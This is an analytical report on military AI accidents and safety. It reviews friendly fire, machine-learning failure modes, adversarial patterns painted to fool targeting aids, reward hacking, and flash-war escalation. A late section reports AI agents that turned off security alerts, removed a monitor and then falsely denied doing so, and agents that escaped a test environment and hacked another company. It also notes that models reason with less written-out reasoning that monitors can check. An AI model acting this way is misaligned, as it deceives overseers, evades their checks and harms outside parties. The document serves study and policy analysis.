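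Friendly fire followed a similar pattern. It accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent, in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on some vehicles and thought it might be the panels that mark friendly forces. They asked their controller, who wrongly replied that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, and they killed a British soldier.

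These cases are strong evidence that having a person at the trigger is not enough to prevent accidents, but weaker evidence of how much that person helps. The figures are shares of casualties, not error rates, and they leave out every attack that a soldier rightly called off, because those attacks harmed nobody. Lewis also relied heavily on earlier studies that he had written or co-written.

### Safeguards before the trigger pull

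Lewis's main example of a successful remedy came from the international force in Afghanistan. New rules in 2005, 2007 and 2008 had failed to prevent incidents with many civilian casualties. After an attack at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates, the new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, changed how the force planned operations. For example, planners put snipers in position beforehand so that troops would need artillery or bombs less often. Surveillance crews recorded normal daily life in an area so that troops would be less likely to mistake it for enemy activity.

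The force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. Lewis attributed the drop to soldiers having fewer judgments to make under pressure. His explanation is plausible, but he gave no figures for the drop and did not separate the effects of the new procedures from those of other changes in the war.

Lewis also cited a comparison of drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. Drones had a rate of civilian casualty incidents ten times higher, although many people had expected their precise weapons and good cameras to make them safer for civilians. Lewis blamed a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and lax procedures among forces who assumed that a precise weapon was a safe one. He cautioned that the result applied only to that time and setting. The report does not specify the number of strikes or whether drones and crewed aircraft flew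 similar missions, so the figure cannot show how much of the difference came from the targeting process.

Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) had likewise treated the whole targeting process as a means of human control. Lewis applied the idea to the Patriot battery that shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. An early-warning aircraft was tracking the plane as friendly, but the Patriot's operators did not match that report to their own radar track. Planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the battery did not consult a higher headquarters that might have known more. Fixing any one of these problems might have saved the pilot without any change to the Patriot.

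CNA's accounts of this shootdown are inconsistent. In March 2018 Lewis, like Scharre, wrote that the system fired automatically. In August 2018 and in 2019, he wrote that the operator approved the attack. If the March version is right, the shootdown is a poor example of bad human judgment about when to fire, because nobody decided to attack that particular target.

### The fears that Lewis discounted

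In *AI and Autonomy in War* (August 2018), Lewis argued that public debate was focused on the wrong dangers. He compared the debate to the oil company BP, whose chief executive required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking, three years before the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Lewis compared common fears from the media and international meetings with the state of the technology and the way militaries authorize force.

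| Fear | Lewis's answer |
|---|---|
| AI will destroy humanity | This would require general AI, which is decades away if it is possible at all. |
| Autonomous weapons are unlawful because the public finds them abhorrent | Opinion changes too easily to be a source of law. People once feared telephones and computers too. |
| Nobody will be accountable for a machine's crimes | The chain of command remains responsible, as it is for a cruise missile. |
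| Machines cannot tell fighters from civilians | Some can in some settings, such as air defense, and militaries should use them only there. |

The argument about public opinion concerns the Martens Clause, a provision first adopted in 1899 that invokes "the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch had cited a 2013 survey in which 68 percent of Americans who expressed a view opposed fully autonomous weapons.

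Lewis concluded that the risk behind these fears was low in practice, measuring it by outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire. This was a judgment, because he had no failure rates for autonomous weapons and estimated no probabilities. It also does not address the fears about legality and accountability, which would still apply even if the weapons rarely hit the wrong target.

His answer on accountability also leaves unclear who would be responsible for a fault that nobody could have foreseen. He wrote that decision-makers are responsible for a weapon's fault if they could have anticipated it, but he also warned that AI systems may not be fully predictable and may change after testing.

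His answer about distinguishing fighters from civilians depends on troops using each system only where it works. Yet he reported that troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had used unfamiliar equipment in ways its designers did not intend.

Lewis thought *Slaughterbots*, a film in which small armed drones hunt civilians, made no case for a new treaty, because the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians. But the film raised one concern for him because it reminded him of American "signature strikes" in Pakistan, in which drones attacked unidentified people who showed signs of belonging to a militant group. Some of the dead were noncombatants, including hostages. Machine learning could find such signs in far more data while making it harder to explain why someone became a target. Lewis wanted governments to forbid using AI in such strikes.

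### The risks he thought neglected

Several of the neglected risks involve problems that people routinely correct with little notice. Military units often misunderstand each other and usually resolve it by talking, but an autonomous vehicle out of radio contact cannot do this. It also cannot ask a person to check data that conflict, or that agree but are misleading. A system that keeps learning is harder to test because it may change after testers approve it. Militaries also often fail to keep the data they would need to train it.

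Lewis also thought that policymakers paid too little attention to AI that helps choose targets but does not fire. By 2018 the US military was using such AI through Project Maven, which scans drone video and suggests which objects are people, buildings or vehicles, but debate was mostly about autonomous weapons.

An earlier report by Lewis, summarized in CNA's *Insights for the Third Offset*, dealt with another neglected problem, military systems that do not work together. CNA wrote in 2017 that such problems had been persistent in the US military, increased the risk of friendly fire and civilian casualties, and could be worse with autonomous systems. It recommended monitoring for misidentifications, building in robust ways to recognize friendly forces, and making better use of information about their locations. It also called for criteria for the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons.

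Lewis later explained how poor connections lead to friendly fire. In most of the incidents he had analyzed, somebody in the force knew that the target was friendly, but the information did not reach the shooter. Sometimes the shooter's sensor could not detect the marking, as when troops displayed an orange panel and the aircraft carried an infrared sensor. An autonomous weapon with perfect software could make the same mistake if nobody sent it the right information. The problem was still under discussion in 2025, when CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* examined how to make the department's autonomous systems work together.

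Lewis based his August 2018 recommendations on this diagnosis. He advised militaries to address safety in operations, training, testing and law as well as in the weapon itself. He advised diplomats to discuss general AI separately from existing systems, support their arguments with evidence, and consider how AI might reduce harm.

### The Navy action plan

In August 2019 Lewis and Vavrichek (2019) drafted *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy*. Lewis's safety plan followed in September. Lewis told the Navy to take six steps:

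- Convene a board to examine the uses, benefits and risks of AI and to propose ways of fighting with it.
- Run regular experiments, particularly on autonomous systems and on people working with machines.
- Use the results to refine those ways of fighting, with safety as one of the aims.
- Assess each experiment rigorously, including how far operators should trust the system.
- Work with universities and companies on bias, unpredictability and tampering.
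- Make someone responsible for AI safety and manage the risks of each application deliberately.

The fifth step reflected the concentration of expertise in technology companies. According to Lewis, the five largest American technology companies spent about 15 times as much on research and development in 2018 as the US government spent on information technology research.

The plan is more concrete about autonomous weapons and describes nine ways to reduce their risk. If the Navy wanted autonomous boats to defend a port, it could place sensors farther out to gain time, have the boats warn an approaching vessel, and give them a way to disable it before they use lethal force. Commanders could vary the degree of autonomy with the threat, supervise the boats, keep track of who is nearby, and limit the area or the types of target. With no sailors aboard to protect, a boat could also move closer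 to check a suspicious vessel. If an enemy jammed the boat's radio, it could return to a set location instead of choosing targets alone.

Lewis argued that safety need not make a force less effective. After special operations forces in Afghanistan reviewed their targeting, they harmed civilians less often and succeeded more often. His argument makes sense for misidentification, because attacking a civilian by mistake does not advance the mission. It is less convincing for some of the nine measures. A boat that returns to base whenever someone jams its radio is safer, but an enemy could end its mission by jamming it. The plan also sets no deadlines, budgets or acceptable levels of risk, so the Navy could follow all six steps and still field a dangerous weapon.

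### From ethical principles to engineering questions

The Defense Department's ethical principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but an engineer cannot test a weapon against words like these. Stumborg and colleagues intended their list of 565 questions to solve this problem. They started with 4,641 concerns and removed duplicates, concerns that autonomy did not create, concerns outside law and ethics, and anything that nobody could measure, test or act on.

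One of the questions is whether a system can report its malfunctions to its operator. During development, an engineer would rewrite this as a requirement that the system "shall" report malfunctions. Stumborg and colleagues wanted to treat features that enable ethical use as a key performance parameter, an essential attribute that a contractor must deliver and testers must be able to measure. For example, a contract might require the system to report 95 percent of simulated faults within two seconds.

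The commander would ask the question again before a mission, because the answer depends on the circumstances. A system that passed its tests may be unable to report anything if the enemy jams its radio, and a tired operator may miss the report. If the answer could be no, the commander must reduce the risk or knowingly accept it. The same choice comes up earlier if a program manager cannot afford secure communications and passes the risk on to the fleet.

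This improves on a bare principle because somebody has to answer the question and can later be held to the answer. But it only works for malfunctions that the system can detect. A program that labels a friendly plane as a missile with high confidence would not detect a malfunction to report. Stumborg and colleagues included other questions about testing and identification, but a checklist of known concerns will not reveal a failure that nobody has thought of. They also did not rank the 565 questions, reasoning that their importance depends on the mission, so a commander with little time would have to decide which ones to ask.

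### AI as a safeguard for civilians

If human error causes many wrong attacks, software that catches those errors could save lives. Lewis suggested that AI could help distinguish civilians from fighters and warn commanders when people move into a target area. It could also help them anticipate indirect harm. When coalition aircraft destroyed a bridge in Raqqa, Syria, no civilian deaths were reported from the strike itself, but the bridge carried the city's main water pipe. About 200,000 people lost their safe water supply, according to reports cited by CNA. A program that combined maps of pipes, power lines and hospitals might have warned the planners.

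Lewis argued that states might have a legal duty to use autonomous weapons if these proved safer for civilians. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing their means of attack. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a comparison of civilian harm with and without autonomous weapons, which nobody had yet made. His examples were things AI could do in principle, not results from trials.

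More recent statements confirm that AI is changing targeting, but not that it is protecting civilians. CNAS wrote in May 2025 that AI was making targeting more efficient in militaries around the world, and that the dangers of AI and autonomous systems were "real and significant". Greater efficiency could increase the danger to civilians, even if a person still approves every attack. Suppose ten analysts check 40 possible targets in an eight-hour shift, which allows two hours of one analyst's time for each. If software proposes 400 targets and the staff stays the same, each gets 12 minutes. If 5 percent of the targets are wrong in both cases, the analysts must catch 20 mistakes instead of two, with a tenth of the time to check each target.

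The effect on civilians depends on whether commanders use the time that AI saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that shifting decisions to machines may reduce human error while introducing new kinds of mistakes. A fall in one type of error would therefore not by itself show that civilians are safer.

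### Where Lewis and Scharre disagree

Lewis and Scharre both wanted better training and testing and warned against trusting machines too much. Several of Lewis's nine measures, such as limiting where a weapon may attack, would also reduce what Scharre called damage potential.

Lewis and Scharre disagree about how to judge an autonomous weapon. Lewis wanted to compare its rate of wrong attacks with that of human-operated weapons. Scharre was concerned that a single flaw could be repeated in many attacks, which applies even if the autonomous weapon has the lower rate.

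Suppose human crews make 20 wrong attacks a year. An autonomous weapon makes none in most years, but each year there is a 1-in-20 chance that a hidden flaw causes 300. It averages 15 a year, so it passes Lewis's test. Yet an analyst with five years of data would have a 77 percent chance of seeing no wrong attacks and might then conclude that the weapon was nearly perfect. Lewis's comparison is the right one for ordinary errors in a long war. But an average can hide rare failures that many weapons share, and for these Scharre's concern is more important, especially in a crisis between nuclear powers.

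CNA's cases also bear on Scharre's recommendation to keep a person in the loop. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in the brightly colored clothes that Afghan women often wear. They were too late to prevent the attack but cut it short, as Scharre would expect of a human fail-safe. Near Nasiriyah in 2003, however, American aircraft attacked a company of US Marines at least eight times over about 20 minutes before anyone realized the mistake. At least ten Marines died. People too can evidently repeat an error when they all rely on the same false report.

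Lewis's remedy lets planners guard against errors they expect, such as confusing farmers with fighters, but not easily against a software flaw that nobody has found. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* proposes using autonomous weapons in lower-risk settings first and learning from them before moving to harder ones. This would reveal common errors where they do less harm, but it might not reveal a flaw that appears only in a real war, against an enemy who is trying to trigger it.

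Militaries could settle part of the disagreement by recording more than casualties. To calculate an error rate, they would need to know how many targets each kind of weapon correctly left alone in similar missions and surroundings. To measure the value of a person in the loop, they would need to record how often operators rejected a machine's recommendation and whether they were right to do so. To address Scharre's concern, they could record the time between a first wrong attack and the order to stop, and the number of further attacks in between. Exercises and simulations could supply some of these figures before a war.

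## How machine learning systems fail in military and civilian use

Scharre and Lewis mostly studied accidents in which people made mistakes or software followed rules that engineers had written. Machine learning can fail in further ways, because its rules emerge from training data. Arnold and Toner described these failures in their July 2021 CSET brief and illustrated them with 12 invented accidents, two of them military. They distinguished three classes:

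- In a robustness failure, unusual or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction.
- In a specification failure, a system pursues a goal subtly different from the one its designer or operator intended.
- In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it is running.

CSET explained the technical causes of machine learning failures in a series of short papers, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. In the overview, CSET pointed out that engineers can validate an aircraft thoroughly enough to make failure extremely unlikely, but cannot give a similar guarantee for machine learning.

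### Glare that looks like a missile launch

A machine learning system is especially likely to malfunction when the data it receives in use differ from its training data, a mismatch researchers call distributional shift. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented examples, a phone app that detects skin cancer does very well in field tests but misses cancers on dark skin, because its developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. More tests on the same kind of data would not have revealed the problem.

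People cannot always tell which differences from the training data will affect a model's performance. In its paper on robustness, CSET noted that a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs will probably work on color ones, but it cannot identify a fish if it was not trained on any.

Arnold and Toner's missile-defense scenario, also invented, begins with this kind of mismatch. US Strategic Command runs a system named Global Eye, which scans live data and is allowed to fire interceptors on its own if it detects a missile launch with high certainty. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait cause a glare on the horizon, which the software classifies as a series of launches, and it fires. Chinese early-warning radar picks up the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, who believe they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

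Requiring high certainty gives less protection than it seems to. A typical classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. With two answers, the probability of "launch" is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the difference between the scores. If the glare produces *s* = 6, the software will report a launch with 99.75 percent certainty. But this figure only compares "launch" with "no launch" and does not measure whether the training data contained anything like the glare.

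Two real events inspired the scenario, and neither involved machine learning. In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. In the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988, the crew were wrong even though the machine was right. These events show that warning systems and frightened people both make mistakes, but in neither did a machine's false alarm lead automatically to an attack. A closer precedent is the Patriot battery that, in Scharre's account, fired at a nonexistent missile in 2003.

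### Patterns painted to fool a targeting aid

An enemy can also cause a robustness failure with an adversarial input, which is designed to make a model give the wrong answer. In the other military scenario, the US Air Force builds a targeting aid named Elendil, which finds enemy vehicles in drone footage faster and more accurately than human analysts. Insurgents steal its code from a contractor's server and use it to design one pattern that Elendil reliably labels as an enemy vehicle and another that it labels as harmless.

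The insurgents paint the harmless pattern on the roofs of their own vehicles and the enemy pattern on several school buses in a poorly secured lot. The next morning, their leader's convoy sets out as the buses make their rounds, and Elendil marks the buses as enemy vehicles. Air Force analysts, who have intelligence that the leader is about to move, order strikes on the buses. The strikes kill 140 children, and the convoy escapes.

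The stolen copy lets the insurgents calculate what to paint. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.02. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.03, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 6. That could take the score from −3 to 3, and the reported probability of an enemy vehicle from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, although a person would barely notice the change in the image.

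Real image classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of one can use a similar calculation to find the changes that most affect its output. Painting a roof to fool a classifier is harder than altering pixels in a file, because the paint covers only part of the picture and has to work from different heights and angles and in different light. The painted pattern therefore usually has to be much bolder.

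The attack on the buses is hypothetical, but Arnold and Toner based it on real experiments. Researchers made computer vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. Others made a model turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle. These experiments are good evidence that physical patterns can fool a classifier, but weaker evidence that insurgents could fool a military classifier viewing the patterns from the air.

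The painted pattern in this scenario deceives only the software, so anyone who looked carefully at the footage would probably recognize a school bus. Arnold and Toner assumed that the analysts acted "in the heat of the moment", so the accident depends on automation bias as well as on the paint. An analyst who checked the footage before each strike would be a better safeguard than a Patriot operator, who sees only an icon.

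### Objectives that leave something out

A system can also cause harm by doing exactly what its designers told it to do. To train a model, engineers write an objective function, a formula that scores the model's performance, and the training procedure adjusts the model to improve its score. Rudner and Toner (2021) explained in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that this formula is usually a simplified substitute for what people want.

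They called the designer's intention the ideal specification, the formula the design specification, and the system's behavior the revealed specification. For example, a designer may want a robot to move a mug without breaking anything. The formula might penalize the robot for being slow, putting the mug in the wrong place or coming too close to other objects, but not for spilling the coffee on the way.

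Reward hacking occurs when a system achieves the goal it was programmed to pursue in a way that defeats what its designers intended. In one experiment, a boat in a racing video game earned more points by circling in a harbor, where it repeatedly caught fire, than by finishing the race. A tic-tac-toe program won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software.

Arnold and Toner imagined the same failure in a chip factory, where managers tell a program to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The program overheats and destroys the machines that make the chips. This improves its score because a line with nothing to package has no outages, whereas normal operation might cause three a quarter.

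Engineers usually notice such crude failures in tests. Rudner and Toner were more worried about subtle ones that show up only after long or large-scale use. Amazon, for example, built a tool that rated job applicants by their similarity to people it had already hired. The company wanted strong candidates, but the tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés that contained words such as "women's". Engineers discovered this only after several months.

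None of the examples of specification failure in these papers is military, but a military one is easy to construct. If developers score a targeting aid only on the share of enemy vehicles it finds in a set of pictures, it can get a perfect score by marking every vehicle as an enemy. Developers would surely notice that and add a penalty for false alarms, but they would then have to decide how many missed enemy vehicles are as bad as one civilian car marked by mistake. Commanders may need a different answer in a crowded city than in an empty desert.

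Rudner and Toner described three partial remedies. A system can imitate human demonstrations, though this does not help with tasks that people cannot do. It can learn from people who compare its attempts, which is how researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Engineers can also design it to treat its objective only as evidence of what they want, which makes it more cautious in unfamiliar situations. None of these methods guarantees good behavior. Even human feedback can be gamed. Arnold and Toner mentioned another robot that learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding.

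### Systems that people cannot fully test, explain or stop

People could prevent much of this harm by finding flaws before a system goes into use or by stopping the system in time. Testing is difficult because there are so many possible inputs. Even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

Testers therefore check a sample. If they find no mistakes in 1,000 decisions, they can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent, since (1 − 0.003)^1,000 is about 0.05. A system that makes a million decisions a day could then make up to 3,000 mistakes daily. This limit holds only if the decisions in use resemble those in the sample, which distributional shift prevents.

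Navy testers traditionally compare software with a written description of what it should do in each situation. Kroll and Berzins (2022) pointed out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a machine learning system has no such description, because its data and training objective define its behavior. Engineers can sometimes show that any behavior within certain limits will be safe, but Kroll and Berzins warned that such claims rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate.

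An explanation of how a system reaches its answers might make up for incomplete tests. In a simple model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling, each factor has its own number, and anyone can see which counts for more. A deep neural network may have billions of numbers, connected in complex ways. In their *Key Concepts in AI Safety* paper on interpretability, Rudner and Toner (2021) considered "black box" a misleading name for such a network, because researchers can see all of its numbers and understand the mathematics. But researchers cannot relate those numbers to ideas that people use, so they cannot explain, for example, why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

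One partial solution is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. One such map showed that a network recognized a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. A similar map might show the Army that its tank detector was relying on sand. But the map would not show how the detector would respond to a tank in a forest, or how reliable the detector was overall.

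Finally, people may be unable or unwilling to stop a system that is visibly going wrong. In another of Arnold and Toner's hypothetical scenarios, software sends New York's ambulances to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the program's odd decisions have always turned out well. In a different scenario, an autopilot counteracts its pilots' attempts to pull up, and the plane crashes. They based this scenario on the Boeing 737 MAX, which they acknowledged does not use machine learning. They also warned that an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", either by design or because it had learned to do so in training.

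### Five risk factors and four recommendations

Arnold and Toner expected severe accidents to be more likely under five conditions:

- Competitive pressure leads companies and militaries to deploy faulty systems or to cut corners on testing and training.
- In a complex system, one component's error can spread to others in ways that are hard to detect.
- Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene.
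- Untrained users may trust a system too much, and even trained ones lose concentration over long periods.
- When many copies of a model are in use, one flaw can cause accidents in many places at once.

One think-tank analysis gives a fleet of self-driving cars that all use the same image recognition algorithm as an example of a system with many copies. In one of its hypothetical robustness failures, a company updates all its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face. The taxis then stop short whenever they are near buses that carry a rock star's picture, which causes thousands of collisions. A real Chinese facial recognition system had made a similar mistake with a face in a bus advertisement.

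Arnold and Toner's list is sensible, but it adds little independent support to Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons. They cited his articles for competitive pressure and speed, and Perrow's book for complexity. The agreement between CNAS and CSET therefore partly reflects shared sources.

They made four recommendations to the US government. It should collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as it already does for aviation, and consider either protecting companies' sensitive information or making some reports mandatory. It should fund more safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI. It should develop standards and a National AI Testbed, where developers could test their systems on standard data. It should also work with allies, and perhaps with China, which faces the same risks.

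The missile-defense and school bus scenarios are among the deadliest in the brief, but Arnold and Toner's recommendations do not mention the Defense Department. The agencies they mention are civilian, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A public testbed could help a military contractor discover that a classifier fails in unusual light. It would be less useful against a pattern that an enemy had kept secret, and armed forces would be reluctant to report failures that an enemy could exploit.

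### What the incident records show

The brief's scenarios show how a failure could happen, but they don't show how often to expect one. After the glare appears over the Bering Strait, the software must misread it and fire before anyone intervenes, and the Chinese must then mistake the interceptors for an attack and order a strike. If each of these four steps has a 1-in-10 chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of a strike is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 1-in-2 chance, it is 1 in 16. The brief gives no basis for choosing between these figures. Arnold and Toner accepted that their exact scenarios might never occur, but they expected many like them.

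Later records allow a rough check of that expectation. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses. She used more than 200 cases to identify six ways AI causes harm, then sorted a random sample of 200 to check that the categories still fitted. Errors, malfunctions and biased results contributed to 89 of the 200, more than any other cause.

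Many of these cases resemble the simpler failures that Arnold and Toner expected. At least 11 incidents in the database are wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people made mistakes about conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. It miscalculated the hours for more than 19 percent of these people, and nobody found the error until a lawsuit forced the agency and the vendor to inspect the software.

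The records also support the warning about human oversight. The testing company ETS used voice recognition software to look for cheating in an English test for immigrants to Britain. Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a test invalid, but this did not help when both accepted the software's output. Reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and called all the rest questionable. The British government then canceled visas based on these results.

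Adversarial attacks have caused less recorded harm than the school bus scenario might suggest. Most attacks in the database took place in experiments, such as one in which researchers found they could make a Tesla veer into oncoming traffic. The main exception is jailbreaking, in which users word their requests so that a chatbot ignores its safety rules.

Hoffmann's closest category to reward hacking is integration harm, in which a system works as intended but harms people in the setting where it is used. At Starbucks, a program that scheduled shifts to match expected customer numbers gave employees unpredictable hours and incomes. Rudner and Toner might have called the program's objective incomplete.

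The database does not record how often AI systems worked properly, so these figures are not accident rates. It also relies on news reports, which overrepresent striking incidents. It is a poor guide to military accidents because armed forces keep many failures secret and because Hoffmann classified AI targeting systems as harmful by design, since their purpose is to cause harm. The absence of a case like the school buses is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

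Hoffmann also concluded that the risk of harm had so far depended only weakly on a model's capability. She based this on examples of harm from simple, single-purpose systems rather than on a measurement of capability. The examples show that simple systems can be dangerous, but they don't show that more advanced systems are only slightly more dangerous.

### AI agents that weakened their own monitoring

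Arnold and Toner warned in 2021 that a system might resist control, but they had no example of one that had learned to do so. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases that come close. Both involved agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on a computer.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while making a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of the company's chat system, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent, while migrating a program, removed the program's connection to a monitor so that the result would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user it had not.

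Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation but suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that both cases arose in internal coding work and that OpenAI did not count them among its most severe.

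These cases support a modest version of the 2021 warning. The agents weakened human oversight without being asked to. But this may have been a specification failure, in which they followed instructions too literally, rather than an attempt to escape control. The false denial is harder to explain this way, though a single false statement does not establish a motive. Either way, the security team stopped receiving alerts.

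In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and plenty of time to work on it. This resembles reward hacking, because an agent that cannot reach its goal by permitted means can still score well by breaking the rules.

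Human oversight failed too. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the company missed this and other warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, so the incident may exaggerate the risk from those models. It better illustrates what can happen when an organization tests a powerful system before its safeguards are ready.

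Interpretability could help distinguish an overly literal agent from a deceptive one, but it is still limited. Anthropic had long aimed to understand neural networks completely, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that its interpretability team was now concentrating on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Rudner and Toner doubted that anyone would soon deploy a truly interpretable network, and so far they have been right, though partial methods have become more useful since 2021.

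Lindsey was also concerned that a simpler method, checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, is losing its value. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, so people or other programs can check it, but newer models can do more of this reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, but these are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

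How far this evidence applies to a military system depends on what the system can do. Elendil only classifies images, and Global Eye only classifies images and fires interceptors, so neither could switch off its own monitor. A software agent that maintains a military network might be able to, if it has permission to change the monitor's code. A military can reduce this risk by running the monitor on a separate system that the agent cannot change, even without knowing why agents behave as they do.

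## How speed and rivalry could turn accidents into escalation

Most accidents in the historical record stayed within one country's forces. Rivalry could make accidents more dangerous, because an opponent's automated systems may react to a mistake before anyone can explain it. Rivalry could also make accidents more common if fear of falling behind leads militaries to deploy systems before they finish testing them.

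### The flash crash of 2010

Scharre's main example of competing machines producing a result nobody wanted was the stock market's fall on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes, then recovered most of the loss that afternoon.

American regulators reported a few months later that the crash began with a program making one very large sale. A sale of that size would normally take several hours, but the program finished in 20 minutes because nobody had set it to account for price or time. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, reacted to the sale, and prices fell rapidly.

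Other investigators disputed this account. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market. A regulatory official said the trader was at least "significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Independent researchers pointed to several causes acting together. Scharre therefore claimed only that automated trading had made the crash worse, which is consistent with all the competing accounts. If the trader did contribute, the comparison with war is arguably closer, since an enemy would also try to provoke an opponent's software into a harmful reaction.

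### From a flash crash to a flash war

In a 2018 Foreign Policy article, Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it. Militaries, like stock traders, hide their algorithms from competitors, act on incomplete information and gain by being faster.

Neither side could find the danger by testing its own weapons, as a simple example shows. Suppose two countries, Blue and Red, patrol the same strait with armed drones. Blue's drones fire four shots for every five they receive, and Red's fire three for every two. A Red drone malfunctions and fires ten shots. Blue's drones fire back eight, Red's fire back twelve, and each side's volleys keep growing by 20 percent per round until somebody intervenes or the ammunition runs out. If Red's drones had fired six shots for every five, the exchange would have slowly died out.

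The exchange grows if the product of the two ratios is more than one, and here it is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Blue may think its rule is restrained, but it cannot calculate the product without knowing Red's rule, which Red keeps secret.

Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gave two reasons why this uncertainty would last. A more adaptable enemy could easily beat a perfectly predictable weapon, so militaries will want some unpredictability. They will also keep replacing their systems, so what they learn from one encounter may not apply to the next generation.

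Leys also feared that a weapon might adopt a strategy its commanders had never foreseen, that of firing first. He pointed to AlphaGo, which played against itself and developed strategies that experts found completely alien. This worry applies mainly to systems that learn tactics from simulated combat. A drone that follows fixed rules of fire, like those in the example, cannot invent a strategy, though its rules can still interact badly with an opponent's.

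### Where the comparison is weak

After the crash, regulators introduced more "circuit breakers", which halt trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly. Small flash crashes continued, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 circuit breakers tripped across several exchanges. Circuit breakers interrupt sudden price swings but evidently do not prevent them. They work because an exchange has authority over all its traders and can stop them all at once.

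Nobody has that authority in a war. A military could build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, for example by making drones stop after three shots until an officer approves more. But if the enemy's drones keep firing, the ones that stop will be easy targets. A commander who expects this may set the limit high or switch it off in a crisis, when it would be most useful.

In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. A sell order takes effect almost at once, but ships and aircraft take time to travel, and missiles run out. Rodriguez, summarizing her later interview with Scharre, noted that logistics limit the speed of physical warfare but that cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. A flash war is therefore more plausible between computer networks, or between drones and missile defenses already within range of each other, than between fleets on opposite sides of an ocean.

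Trading programs are also connected to the same market all day with permission to trade, whereas rival weapons would have to meet while both had permission to fire. If they did, an automated exchange might sink several ships in a few minutes, but governments would still have to decide whether to continue fighting. A serious incident is therefore more likely than a whole war fought without leaders' involvement. However, those leaders would have to decide amid public anger over the dead, and a ceasefire could not reverse the deaths the way a market can recover its losses.

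### Danzig's doubts about superiority and human control

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig argued that the American military would sometimes lose control of what it created. The United States seeks better technology than its rivals partly to deter them from attacking, but deterrence doesn't prevent accidents because nobody chooses to have them. Rivals also tend to acquire new technology soon after its invention, and Danzig expected many of them to spend less on safety.

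As more countries deploy complex systems, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten kinds of system can interact in 45 pairs, and 20 kinds in 190. Danzig concluded that progress toward superiority would probably increase the risk of losing control. He thought nobody could reliably estimate this risk or eliminate it.

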